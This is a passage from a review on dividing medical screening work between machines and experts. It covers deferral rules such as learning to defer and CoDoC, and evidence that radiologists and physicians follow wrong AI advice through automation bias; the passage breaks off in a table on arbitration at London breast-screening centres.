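Chow's rule assumes that deferral costs the same for every case, as if the expert were equally reliable on all of them. Let q be the chance that the expert is right about this particular case, and let c now cover only the expert's time. Deferral then costs 1 − q + c on average, and it is worthwhile when that is less than 1 − p:

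defer if q − c > p

Suppose the machine's diagnosis has an 85% chance of being correct, and c, the penalty for deferring to an expert, is 0.1. Deferring is worthwhile if the expert is right about 97% of such cases, since 0.97 − 0.1 = 0.87, which is more than 0.85, but not if the expert is right about only 90%, which gives 0.80. Chow's rule would defer to either expert, because it only checks whether the machine's probability of being correct is below 1 − c, which is 0.9 here.

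*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) proves that comparing p with q gives the fewest errors when reading is free and all errors count equally. The proof holds even if the expert has information that the machine lacks, such as a patient's history, because the rule needs only the expert's average accuracy on cases that look alike to the machine.

### Unequal costs and two thresholds

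In screening, a missed disease is much worse than a false alarm. Suppose a miss costs 500, a false alarm costs 1 and an expert reading costs 0.2. The expert has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. For a person whose probability of disease is p, the average costs are:

- machine clears the case: 500p
- machine recalls the person: 1 − p
- expert reads and decides: 0.2 + (0.2 × 500p) + 0.05(1 − p) = 0.25 + 99.95p

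Clearing a case has a lower expected loss than an expert reading when 500p < 0.25 + 99.95p, or when p is below about 0.0006 (0.25 ÷ 400.05). Recalling has a lower expected loss than an expert reading when 1 − p < 0.25 + 99.95p, or when p is above about 0.0074 (0.75 ÷ 100.95). The expert should therefore read cases with a probability of disease between about 1 in 1,600 and 1 in 135, while the machine clears those below this range and recalls those above it.

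| Probability of disease | Cost if machine clears | Cost if machine recalls | Cost if expert reads | Cheapest choice | Saving from the expert's verdict, before paying for the reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.28 | Machine clears | 0.07 |
| 0.1% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.35 | Expert reads | 0.35 |
| 0.2% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.45 | Expert reads | 0.75 |
| 0.5% | 2.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 | Expert reads | 0.45 |
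| 2% | 10.00 | 0.98 | 2.25 | Machine recalls | −1.07 |

The most suspicious cases can skip expert review and go straight to recall, because the expert's reading would not change the decision. This expert misses a fifth of diseased people, so someone with a 2% chance of disease still has about a 0.4% chance after the expert calls the images normal. Under the assumptions here, recall is worthwhile for anyone whose chance is above 0.2%.

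The band depends heavily on the weights. If a miss has a weight of 100 instead of 500, the expert should read cases with a probability of cancer between about 0.3% and 3.6%. The original weights would probably justify many more recalls than English breast screening makes, since 22% of the women it recalls have cancer.

The calculation also assumes that the expert is equally good at finding disease whatever score the machine gives. Machines and experts tend to miss some of the same cancers, so the expert's sensitivity may be lower among low-scoring cases. If the expert's sensitivity for those cases is 40% instead of 80%, the lower threshold doubles to about 0.00125. The machine should then clear more cases alone, because the expert would find fewer cancers by reading them.

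The machine's score must also be an accurate probability. A service that wanted to check a predicted risk of 0.0006 would have to follow about 16,000 people with that score to see ten with the disease.

### When expert hours run out

A service without enough experts to read the whole band should rank cases by the saving in the table's last column and have experts read from the top until their time runs out. This has the same effect as raising the price of a reading. If the effective price rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the band narrows to between about 0.14% and 0.45%, so the machine clears and recalls more people. The last cases to go without an expert reading are those near 0.2%, where clearing and recalling cost about the same. At a price above about 0.75, no reading is worthwhile.

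A cap on reading hours can therefore move work to the assessment clinic, where the same radiologists may have to see the extra people recalled. A service with a fixed number of clinic appointments also needs a cap on recalls.

Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, treat the division of work as a general problem of allocating a fixed total of expert effort. A planner can assign different amounts to different cases, perhaps none to an easy one and three opinions to a hard one, so that time saved on easy cases is used for extra opinions on hard ones. The aim is to minimise the sum of the machine's errors on the cases it decides and the experts' errors on the rest.

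They tested the idea on photographs of the retina. Several doctors had graded each image separately for diabetic eye disease, and a group of doctors had then agreed on a final grade, which the researchers treated as correct. Individual doctors were wrong on roughly 5.5% of the images and the machine on about 4%. The doctors were more reliable than the machine on only about 5% of the images. Even so, the best division of the work lowered the error rate to roughly 3.5%, partly because doctors who no longer had to grade the easy images could give extra opinions on the others.

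Raghu and colleagues trained two further networks to rank the images, one to predict the doctors' errors and one to predict the machine's. They gave the machine the images on which it had the largest expected advantage. This beat both full automation and full human reading. Ranking by the machine's uncertainty alone, which is much simpler, also beat both, but by less. A ranking based on the true error rates, which no service could know in advance, did far better than either ranking, so most of the possible gain depends on predicting individual errors more accurately.

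The trained ranking also identified a group, 44% of the images, on which the machine made no errors. A service could let the machine read such a group alone even if it considered a machine's mistake much worse than a doctor's. But the test set was small compared with a screening programme, so the machine might still make errors on such a group when screening a million people. The researchers also tried many ways of splitting the work on the same images and reported the best, so 3.5% is somewhat optimistic.

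### Learning to defer

Raghu and colleagues trained their machine first and worked out the division afterwards. Madras and colleagues had already proposed training the two together, an approach they called "learning to defer". Their machine can answer or say "pass", and a pass sends the case to an outside decision-maker whom the training cannot change. Training minimises the errors of the whole system:

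system loss = machine's loss on the cases it decides + expert's loss on the cases it passes

If the expert's loss is the same for every case, this reduces to the older method, in which the machine receives a fixed penalty for each pass. If the loss varies, the machine can learn to pass cases where the expert is strong and keep those where the expert is weak. It can also learn to pass fewer cases from a group of patients whom the expert judges unfairly. Madras and colleagues could not easily obtain records of real decisions, so they tested the method on partly artificial ones.

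Minimising this loss directly is hard because each case either passes or does not, and a small change in the machine usually changes nothing. Mozannar and Sontag replace it with a smoother loss that treats "defer" as an additional class. A machine that sorts mammograms into "healthy" and "cancer" gets a third output, and the three outputs always add up to 1. For each past case, the loss is:

loss = −log(output for the true class) − E × log(output for "defer")

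Here E is 1 if the expert was right about the case and 0 if not. When the expert was wrong (E = 0), training raises only the output for the true class. When the expert was right (E = 1), training also raises the output for "defer", and the two outputs compete for shares of the same total.

Suppose that 70% of a group of similar-looking cases are cancer and that the expert is right about 80% of the group. With enough training, the machine's outputs settle at 0.7 ÷ 1.8 = 0.39 for "cancer", 0.3 ÷ 1.8 = 0.17 for "healthy" and 0.8 ÷ 1.8 = 0.44 for "defer", so it defers because that output is the largest. If the expert were right about only 60%, the outputs would be 0.44, 0.19 and 0.38, and the machine would answer "cancer". Choosing the largest output always gives the same decision as comparing the chance that the likelier diagnosis is right with the chance that the expert is right, which is why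 Mozannar and Sontag call the loss consistent.

This guarantee holds for a machine flexible enough to learn any pattern. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) points out that if the machine can learn only a limited set of patterns, training with this loss or several that followed it may fail to find a perfect division of the cases, even when one exists within that set.

Training the machine and the deferral rule together helps most when the machine has limited capacity. Mozannar and Sontag give the example of an expert who judges one of two groups of patients perfectly and a machine too simple to learn both. If the machine is trained alone, it learns a compromise that works for neither group. Training it with the deferral rule lets it specialise in the second group and leave the first to the expert. But the service then depends on that expert. If someone with different strengths takes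 over, the machine will not be able to make up for their weaknesses in the first group.

### Decision referral and CoDoC

Hospitals often buy a machine that they cannot retrain. They can still use decision referral, in which experts read only the cases that score between a low and a high threshold, because it requires only the machine's score. Christian Leibig and colleagues, some of whom worked at Vara, published the best-known version for breast screening in 2022. They chose thresholds that reached a target accuracy on a separate set of past cases, instead of calculating them from costs as in the worked example.

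Decision referral was tested on stored examinations from the German screening programme. On data from two sites not used to develop the machine, the machine alone, with a sensitivity of 84.6% and a specificity of 91.3%, was less accurate than the average radiologist. But decision referral raised sensitivity by 2.6 percentage points and specificity by 1.0 point compared with a single radiologist, with the machine deciding 63% of cases. Accuracy improved because the machine was very accurate on the cases it decided, and radiologists read the uncertain ones. The comparison was with one radiologist, although German screening uses two, and it included only cancers that screening had found. PRAIM later used a more cautious version in live screening, in which radiologists still read every examination.

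In 2023 Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues at Google published CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), which also accounts for the clinicians' own accuracy. A hospital supplies the machine's score, the clinician's decision and the confirmed diagnosis for a set of past cases, but not the images. CoDoC then estimates how well the clinicians and the machine perform at each score, weighting misses and false alarms as the hospital chooses, and finds the range of scores in which the clinicians do better. A new case in that range goes to a clinician, and the machine decides the others.

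In stored records from British breast screening, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than double reading with arbitration, while missing the same proportion of cancers and reducing clinicians' work by 66%. For tuberculosis, it reduced false positives by 5–15% when paired with three of the five commercial systems tested. Because nobody acted on CoDoC's decisions, the study could not show how clinicians would read once they saw only the cases it sent them.

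CoDoC needs relatively little data because it uses only the score. For the same reason, it must treat two patients with the same score alike, even if one has a condition that the clinician recognises easily and the other does not. A rule that also uses the image could treat them differently, but it would need much more data to learn.

### Choosing among several experts

A hospital also has to decide which expert should get a case, and some experts will be off duty. *MPD2-Router* (Zhan, 2026) describes a rule that decides whether an expert should check an eye photograph for glaucoma and, if so, which of the available experts. Training penalises the rule for exceeding a limit on deferrals and for sending too many cases to the same person. Without the second penalty, a learned rule can overload its best reader. One earlier method in the comparison sent 88% of its deferred cases to a single expert,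 while Zhan's rule sent no expert more than 25%.

The machine alone classified 75.5% of 899 test photographs correctly. With 12 experts and 43.7% of cases deferred, accuracy rose to 96.0%, and the average penalty for misses and false alarms fell from 0.372 to 0.068. In a separate set of runs, raising the limit on deferrals from 25% to 40% increased accuracy from 89.7% to 94.2%. Raising it to 70% added only half a percentage point, so expert time had sharply diminishing returns.

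The improvement came entirely from fewer false alarms. The published percentages correspond to about 211 false alarms for the machine alone and 21 for the rule, but missed cases of glaucoma rose from nine to 15, out of 133. The rule still had a much lower total penalty because, judging from the published totals, a miss counted for only about a third more than a false alarm. If a miss had counted for more than about 32 false alarms, the machine alone would have done better than this rule. A rule trained with those weights would have behaved differently, so a service that adopts a learned rule also accepts the weights used to train it.

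Only one of the study's three photograph collections included ophthalmologists' own glaucoma decisions. Another had expert outlines of structures in the eye, and the third had no expert decisions, so Zhan filled gaps with generated labels.

### Radiologists' real readings

Researchers often simulate the expert by adding errors to the correct answers. In *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, Sun, Strong and Noble (2026) instead used radiologists' actual readings of 324 chest X-rays, made with and without a machine's help. They describe this as the first test of learning to defer on real medical images with human readings, although Raghu and colleagues had used doctors' real grades to divide work seven years earlier.

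Across 14 possible findings, the machine was right 92.0% of the time, the radiologists 91.9%, and the radiologists with the machine's help 92.3%. An ordinary deferral rule, which chose between the machine and an unaided radiologist, reached 92.0%, the same as the machine alone. Sun and colleagues suspect there were too few images for the rule to learn useful differences between the machine and the radiologists.

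They then added a third option, a radiologist reading the case with the machine's output in view. With all three options, the best rule reached 97.5% and passed 38% of cases to radiologists. This approach is attractive because radiologists would see the machine's advice only where it is likely to help. But 97.5% is surprisingly high when no single option exceeded 92.3%, and it needs confirmation on a larger set of real readings. The researchers also found gains on two larger collections, but there they simulated both the machine's answers and the effect of its help.

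The rule performed as well when given only the condition being checked for as when also given the image. It had therefore learned to divide the work by condition, assigning some findings to the machine and others to radiologists. That division could be useful, and a hospital could write it down as a short list, but it falls far short of the original promise of recognising which individual patients need an expert.

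Different radiologists had read different images, so the researchers combined them into one hypothetical expert. The resulting rule suits the group's average, but an individual radiologist may have quite different strengths.

### Experts whose accuracy changes

Even one radiologist's accuracy varies during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity on mammograms was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. The paper therefore lets q depend on the time, because a case that should go to the radiologist at nine o'clock may be safer with the machine at noon.

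They tried two versions of the rule. In one, the machine learns how readily to defer at each point in the day. In the other, it also uses whether the expert's recent decisions were correct. They tested both on chest X-rays with a simulated radiologist, whose accuracy followed the pattern in a study of tired trainees, though with larger swings. The average area under the ROC curve rose from 0.792 with an ordinary deferral rule to about 0.837 with either version.

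The feedback contributed little. In a related test on everyday photographs, removing it lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 percentage points when the expert followed the usual pattern. That is fortunate for screening, where a radiologist's miss may be discovered only years later. Feedback mattered more when the expert's accuracy fell unexpectedly, but in screening it would arrive too late to help. Mou and colleagues say the method needs validation with real clinicians before any high-stakes use.

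The deferral rule can also affect the expert's accuracy. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) examined which chest X-rays three deferral methods passed to the expert. When the methods deferred about 10% of all images, they deferred 38–48% of those showing a collapsed lung. Only 3% of the training images showed this condition. If it was equally rare in the test images, it would have appeared in about 12–16% of the images the expert received.

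To see whether an unusual mix matters, Pesenti and colleagues asked 226 members of the public to sort 150 pictures of galaxies as smooth or not smooth. Participants were right about 72% of the smooth galaxies when half the pictures were smooth, but only 62% when nine in ten were. Accuracy on galaxies that were not smooth also fell when they were the majority. The researchers suggest that long runs of the same answer made people doubt correct judgements, although this was an exploratory finding.

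If radiologists reacted the same way, they would raise more false alarms, because most of the deferred X-rays would still show no collapsed lung. They may well react differently, since they have professional training and expect most images to lack any given condition. Still, most deferral methods estimate q from a period when experts read every case, and q may change once the rule starts choosing their cases. How clinicians respond to knowing that a machine has deferred a case, or to not seeing its prediction, is a separate question.

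### The need for expert decisions

A service with double reading already has years of expert decisions, while some hospitals would have to pay experts to reread old cases. But the rule depends on an estimate of how often the expert is right at each level of risk, and diseased cases are rare. Of 10,000 women screened, about 60 have cancer. If these cancers were spread evenly across ten ranges of the machine's score, each range would contain six. An estimate that the expert finds 80% of the cancers in a range would then have a standard error of about 16 percentage points. The lowest range, where a mistaken estimate would leave cancers unread, would probably contain fewer than six.

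Pooling the decisions of many experts makes the estimates more stable. Madras and colleagues suggest this because people tend to make similar mistakes. But the rule then cannot send a case to the radiologist who is best at it.

A rule learned from past decisions can also inherit the experts' blind spots. If a collection takes its "true" diagnoses from doctors' opinions, a disease that all of them overlook counts as a correct "normal", and the rule learns that experts are reliable on exactly those cases. If doctors have long underdiagnosed a condition in one group of patients, learning to defer could correct for this when later tests have revealed the missed disease, but the records may contain only the doctors' verdicts. Biopsies, laboratory tests and long follow-up are therefore much better sources of the truth than a panel's agreement.

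Once the rule is in use, the service stops collecting expert decisions on the cases assigned to the machine. If the experts improve on those cases, or the machine gets worse, the service cannot tell from the new records which would now do better. Mou and colleagues raise a version of this problem and suggest deferring some cases just to gather information. A screening service could send a small random sample of the machine's cases to experts, though this would take up some of the time it had hoped to save.

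So far, these learned rules have divided only stored or simulated cases, so the studies don't show how the rules affect patients. The nearest evidence from live care comes from MASAI and the Copenhagen programme, which used only the machine's score to choose between one and two expert readings and did not estimate how well the experts would do on each case. A trial of a learned rule would need to compare it with simple score thresholds as well as with ordinary reading, because the thresholds might provide most of the benefit without requiring a record of each expert's mistakes.

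## Do experts catch the machine's errors?

The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) points out that human reviewers do not always notice when the machine is wrong, because they have biases of their own. People who want experts to have the final say assume that experts will catch these errors.

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. An expert makes an error of commission by acting on wrong advice, for example by recalling a healthy woman because the software marked a harmless shadow. An expert makes an error of omission by missing something the machine did not flag. In screening, omissions are usually worse because no further test follows to correct them. The two kinds overlap when the machine labels a case "normal" and the expert agrees but the patient has cancer, because the expert has both followed wrong advice and missed something the machine did not flag.

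### From flight simulators to mammograms

Psychologists first described these errors in aviation. In 1999 Linda Skitka and colleagues gave students a simulated flying task, some with an automated aid that was usually right. Students with the aid missed events it failed to announce and followed its wrong instructions even when reliable instruments contradicted it. *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in infectious-disease medicine, quotes the researchers' explanation that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information or to think hard about what they have.

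In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey traced both kinds of error to attention. Busy people tend to shift their attention away from whatever the automation seems to be handling. They found this in experts as well as novices, and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent it. If this account is right, a machine that rarely fails may be the hardest to supervise, because its users get out of the habit of checking.

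In a 2012 systematic review of automation bias, mostly in health care, Kate Goddard and colleagues estimated from the few experiments they could combine that wrong advice made a wrong decision about 26% more likely. Eugenio Alberdi and colleagues showed omission errors in mammography in 2004. Readers who saw the output of detection software found fewer of the cancers it had left unmarked than similar readers who worked without it.

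### How an experiment isolates the bias

An expert who agrees with a machine's error might have made the same mistake alone, since the case may be hard, so agreement doesn't necessarily show bias. To measure the effect of the machine's advice, researchers need expert readings of the same cases with correct advice, wrong advice and no advice.

Suppose radiologists judge a set of X-rays correctly 70% of the time when working alone, 85% with correct advice and 50% with wrong advice. Wrong advice lowers their accuracy by 20 percentage points, and correct advice raises it by 15. A study that didn't test radiologists working alone would find only the 35-point gap between correct and wrong advice, and couldn't show how much of that gap was harm from wrong advice.

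Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, compared radiologists' readings with and without machine results. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times over about 16 months and decided whether each patient needed a CT scan. They read unaided the first time. In the other three sessions they saw sham machine results, which the researchers had made wrong for 12 of the X-rays (eight false alarms and four misses). The wrong results increased the radiologists' own false alarms and misses. Because the same people read the same images each time, differences in skill or difficulty cannot explain the change, though the radiologists may have remembered some images.

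### Experience helps, but not always enough

In the best-known mammography experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that guides what happens to the patient next. The radiologists believed that an AI system had suggested a category for each mammogram, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The experiment did not include any readings without a suggestion.

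In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without a machine's marks. Some of the marks were false alarms on harmless features that resemble an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery), such as a slight widening where a vessel branches.

| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly, correct suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly, wrong suggestion | Scans rated unremarkable, no machine | Same scans rated unremarkable, false alarm shown |
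|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Wrong advice affected inexperienced readers most in both experiments. The very experienced mammography readers still lost 37 percentage points, while the very experienced aneurysm readers lost none. Both of these groups were small. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) lists five radiologists in the mammography group, and each aneurysm percentage comes from 30 readings.

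The mammography figures are also less alarming than they look. A radiologist who chose the wrong BI-RADS category may not have missed a cancer, because the category could have been too high or off by only one step. Each radiologist also rated each mammogram only once, always with a suggestion, so part of the gap reflects help from correct suggestions.

Pathologists also seem to be susceptible to wrong advice from a machine, though the one available estimate is lower. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Aubreville, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images, first alone and then with a machine's estimate. The machine improved their performance overall, but in 7% of consultations its wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it appeared to make the errors larger. More experienced participants relied less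 on the machine. Those who felt more confident while using it relied on it more, so an expert's confidence is a poor sign that the advice was sound.

### Cancers the machine did not mark

Most of these experiments used invented advice. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) instead used the real errors of Lunit's software and tracked readers' eye movements. Ten readers from the English breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases alone and read them again six weeks later with the software's marks. The cases were 26 cancers that the software had marked, 14 that it had missed, 14 normal mammograms with false marks and six with no marks.

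For the 14 cancers that the machine had missed, readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the machine to 39% with it, or from about ten cancers to five or six. For the normal mammograms that the machine had falsely marked, specificity rose from 21% to 39%, so readers raised fewer false alarms despite those marks.

That second result is surprising if people just follow the machine, but the scores beside the marks may explain it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers had marked a suspicious area when reading without the machine. The machine marked three areas but scored them only 35, 35 and 10 out of 100, and only two readers then marked one. The readers may have taken the low scores as reassurance, which would mean they were relying on the machine in both kinds of case.

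Readers may also have become less willing to recall women in the second round, which would lower sensitivity and raise specificity even if the machine had no effect. The eye-tracking data are some evidence against this. In *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026), readers' gaze changed only when the machine was wrong. But the changes were small. On the cancers that the machine missed, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the eye) per second instead of 0.47. On the normal mammograms with false marks, each fixation lasted 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. A 6% drop in the rate of fixations seems too small to explain the loss of nearly half of the detections. Readers probably also looked at some of the cancers and dismissed them because the machine had not marked them.

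The same shift of attention can help when the machine is right. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) found that radiologists with machine support looked longer at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast, and detected cancer more accurately. The paper describes this as a more efficient search, which is true as long as the cancer is in the marked area.

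Taib and colleagues recommend that manufacturers set thresholds to avoid missed cancers, because readers can dismiss false marks. However, median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no marks to 34 seconds with four or more.

### Doctors who consult a language model

A language model's errors may be harder to notice because it can state them in fluent, well-organised prose. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes this as plausible but found no study that tested it directly. Researchers have tested the more basic question of whether doctors follow a language model's wrong advice.

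*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that Ihsan Qazi of the Lahore University of Management Sciences and colleagues ran in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to question them and how to evaluate their answers. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, ordinary reference sources, or both.

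The 22 physicians in the control group received the model's unaltered recommendations. For the other 22, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. NEJM Clinician describes the errors as clinically significant and reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted the model. Three physicians who did not know which group an answer came from scored the diagnoses considered, the evidence given for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

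| Outcome | Sound advice in all six cases | Wrong advice in three of six | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The intervals in the table come from the preprint. The averages understate the effect of the wrong advice, because both groups had sound advice in the other three cases. If the groups did equally well on those, physicians with wrong advice still chose the correct diagnosis in about 62% of the flawed cases, compared with 90.5% in the control group.

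The trial shows that training and free choice did not protect physicians enough from the model's errors. Because every physician had access to the model, the trial does not show that they would have done better without it. The model's correct advice may explain some of the control group's high score. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals that did measure accuracy without advice. The review reports that wrong advice made participants significantly less accurate than they were with none.

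### From experiments to practice

In these experiments the machine was wrong far more often than would be acceptable in a working service. It gave wrong suggestions for 30% of the mammograms in the main part of the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, missed 35% of the cancers in the eye-tracking study, and was wrong in half the cases for one group in the Pakistani trial. Researchers need many errors to measure how experts respond to them, but this makes the average loss in accuracy a poor guide to the loss in a working service.

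Breast screening finds about 600 cancers per 100,000 women. In a rough calculation based on the Norwegian records, a machine that marked only the top-scoring 10% of examinations would leave about 43 of these cancers unmarked. If the lack of a mark lowered experts' sensitivity for those cancers by 32 percentage points, as in the eye-tracking study, they would miss about 14 more. Even if they missed all 43, the loss would be much smaller than the gain of about 140 cancers per 100,000 women in MASAI, although some of the extra cancers found there might never have caused harm.

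PRAIM provides a rough check from live screening. Radiologists who used its software found fewer cancers among the examinations it classed as normal than radiologists who did not use it. If the software caused that difference, the loss was about six cancers per 100,000 women screened, a similar size. Automation bias could therefore be a problem even in a service that finds more cancers overall.

The calculation assumes that experts respond to a rare error as they do to a common one. Experiment participants who see several wrong suggestions in one sitting may grow suspicious and check more carefully. A radiologist who has seen the machine perform well for months may check less, as Parasuraman and Manzey's account predicts. Real errors may also be subtler than planted ones. For both reasons, the experiments could underestimate how often experts follow a given mistake.

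Other differences from practice could make the experiments understate how well experts catch errors. Participants knew that no patient would suffer if they were wrong. The written cases in the Pakistani trial were fictitious, so the physicians could not examine the patient, order a test or change the diagnosis a week later. The readers in the eye-tracking study were experienced at mammography but had little practice with this kind of software, and with more practice they might have learned which cancers it tends to miss.

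Evidence from ordinary care suggests that the problem also occurs outside the laboratory. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, a disorder of heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary treatment with rhythm drugs and anticoagulants. Some of those clinicians might have made the same mistake unaided, but the study involved real patients and errors that the computer made in ordinary use.

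### Deciding before seeing the advice

Filippo Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, tells trainees to form an opinion before they open the machine's output. He calls this the "cheapest available protection" in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*

An experiment by his own team gives little support to the advice to read first. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that when radiologists saw wrong AI advice from the start, they followed it in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%). When they read first and then saw wrong advice, they changed a correct opinion to match it in 61 of 180 (33.9%). The experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit from reading first, but wrong advice clearly still misled radiologists who had already formed an opinion.

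*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of people interpreting X-ray images, also had participants decide before seeing the machine's advice. Their accuracy then rose by 13.4 percentage points when the advice was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 among students). Participants evidently resisted some of the wrong advice, though a service would still want to know how many correct diagnoses they gave up.

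The kind of result the machine can show after the radiologist's reading probably matters more than whether the radiologist reads first. Under a safety net such as PRAIM's, a wrong alert can cause a needless recall but cannot lead the radiologist to dismiss a cancer already found. If the machine can also show a low score for a case the radiologist correctly suspects, reading first keeps the machine from influencing the search, but the score can still sway the final decision.

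### Displays of confidence

Dratsch suggested in RSNA's announcement that systems should show how likely each output is to be correct. An expert could then check the doubtful outputs most closely.

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomised 72 AI-trained physicians into two groups. Both groups diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. The rating was the average of judgements by three language models from different families.

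Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), though the true benefit could be very small. The gain is about half the loss in the first trial, but the cues may not have removed half the bias, because the two trials used different models and participants. The physicians saw the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it is unclear which of them helped.

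The planted errors may have been unusually easy for the traffic light to detect. The researchers inserted them into one model's recommendation, so the models rating it were not especially likely to make the same errors. When a language model makes a mistake of its own, other models trained on much the same text may make it too, and the traffic light could then show green beside a wrong diagnosis. The trial is good evidence that physicians respond to a warning, but a hospital would still have to find out how often the warning appears when the model makes its own mistakes.

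Similar work has begun in mammography. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias in Screening Mammogram* (Hall, 2026) describes a system that shows radiologists how reliable the machine's interpretation is, with a sensitivity of 93% and a negative predictive value of 94.6%. A screening service that recalled nobody would have a higher negative predictive value, so the test cases must have included far more cancers than usual. Neither figure measures how often radiologists rejected the machine's wrong advice.

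### Explanations and outlines

An explanation can help if it lets the expert see why the machine is wrong. For example, a heatmap (a coloured overlay that shows which part of an image most influenced the machine) might reveal that the machine reacted to a surgical clip. AuntMinnieEurope reports that in the Milan experiment, explanations of this general kind cut how often radiologists followed wrong advice by roughly half, whether they saw the advice first or second. By that estimate, they would still follow wrong advice about one time in six.

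Other studies have been less encouraging. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* concludes that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. Pesapane himself warns that a heatmap shows which areas influenced the machine's assessment but not why, and can make a wrong assessment more convincing. A heatmap also offers little protection against omissions, because the machine does not outline a cancer it has missed.

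In the chest X-ray experiment, Bernstein and colleagues found that when the machine's advice was wrong, radiologists made fewer errors if the machine outlined the area it had flagged as suspicious. They also raised fewer false alarms when they believed the machine's result would not stay in the patient's record. Dratsch had proposed making users feel accountable for their decisions as a safeguard. But a radiologist who expects someone to compare the decision with a stored machine result later may find it safer to agree with the machine.

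### Training and local checks

Every participant in the first Pakistani trial had the training, so the trial can't show whether training works, though it is often taken as proof that it doesn't. Untrained physicians might have done worse. The trial shows only that the machine's errors still had a large effect on physicians after 20 hours of instruction, which agrees with Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion from other fields.

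Training might work better if it taught experts where their own machine fails. Pesapane suggests that radiologists write one line whenever they overrule the machine or its result overrides theirs, so that after a year the department has a record of the machine's weak points. These notes would take little time to write, but they wouldn't include cancers that both the radiologist and the machine missed. The department can find those only by tracing later diagnoses back to earlier images.

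Paola Clauser, a breast radiologist in Vienna, doubts that vigilance alone will be enough. In an editorial on the eye-tracking study, which Hall quotes, she warns that even experienced radiologists who are used to a good machine might not notice when an update to the software or the X-ray equipment makes it worse. She recommends that each hospital regularly test its machine on a separate set of images representative of its patients.

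## Do experts overrule the machine when it is right?

In breast screening, automation neglect (giving a machine's correct advice too little weight) matters most for cancers that human readers would miss. When a machine flags one of these cancers, it can help the woman only if the experts who review the flag agree to recall her.

### Arbitration at two London centres

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested this on stored mammograms from two NHS centres in London. They sampled 50,000 women and analysed 45,602. Most of the others were excluded because Google's software could not process their images. One arm used the recorded opinions of the original two readers, and in the other the software replaced the second reader. Twenty-two screening readers, working in pairs, then made 8,732 new arbitration decisions.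 At one centre they arbitrated only disagreements, and at the other they arbitrated every proposed recall.

The pairs looked at the current and earlier mammograms before they saw the previous opinions. In the machine arm, they also saw boxes the software had drawn around suspicious areas. From 39 months of follow-up, the researchers knew which women later had interval cancers (136) and which had cancers found at the next screening round (235).

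| Outcome | Two human readers, before arbitration | After | First reader and machine, before arbitration | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at the original screen | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Interval cancers | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Cancers found at the next round | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| Specificity | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

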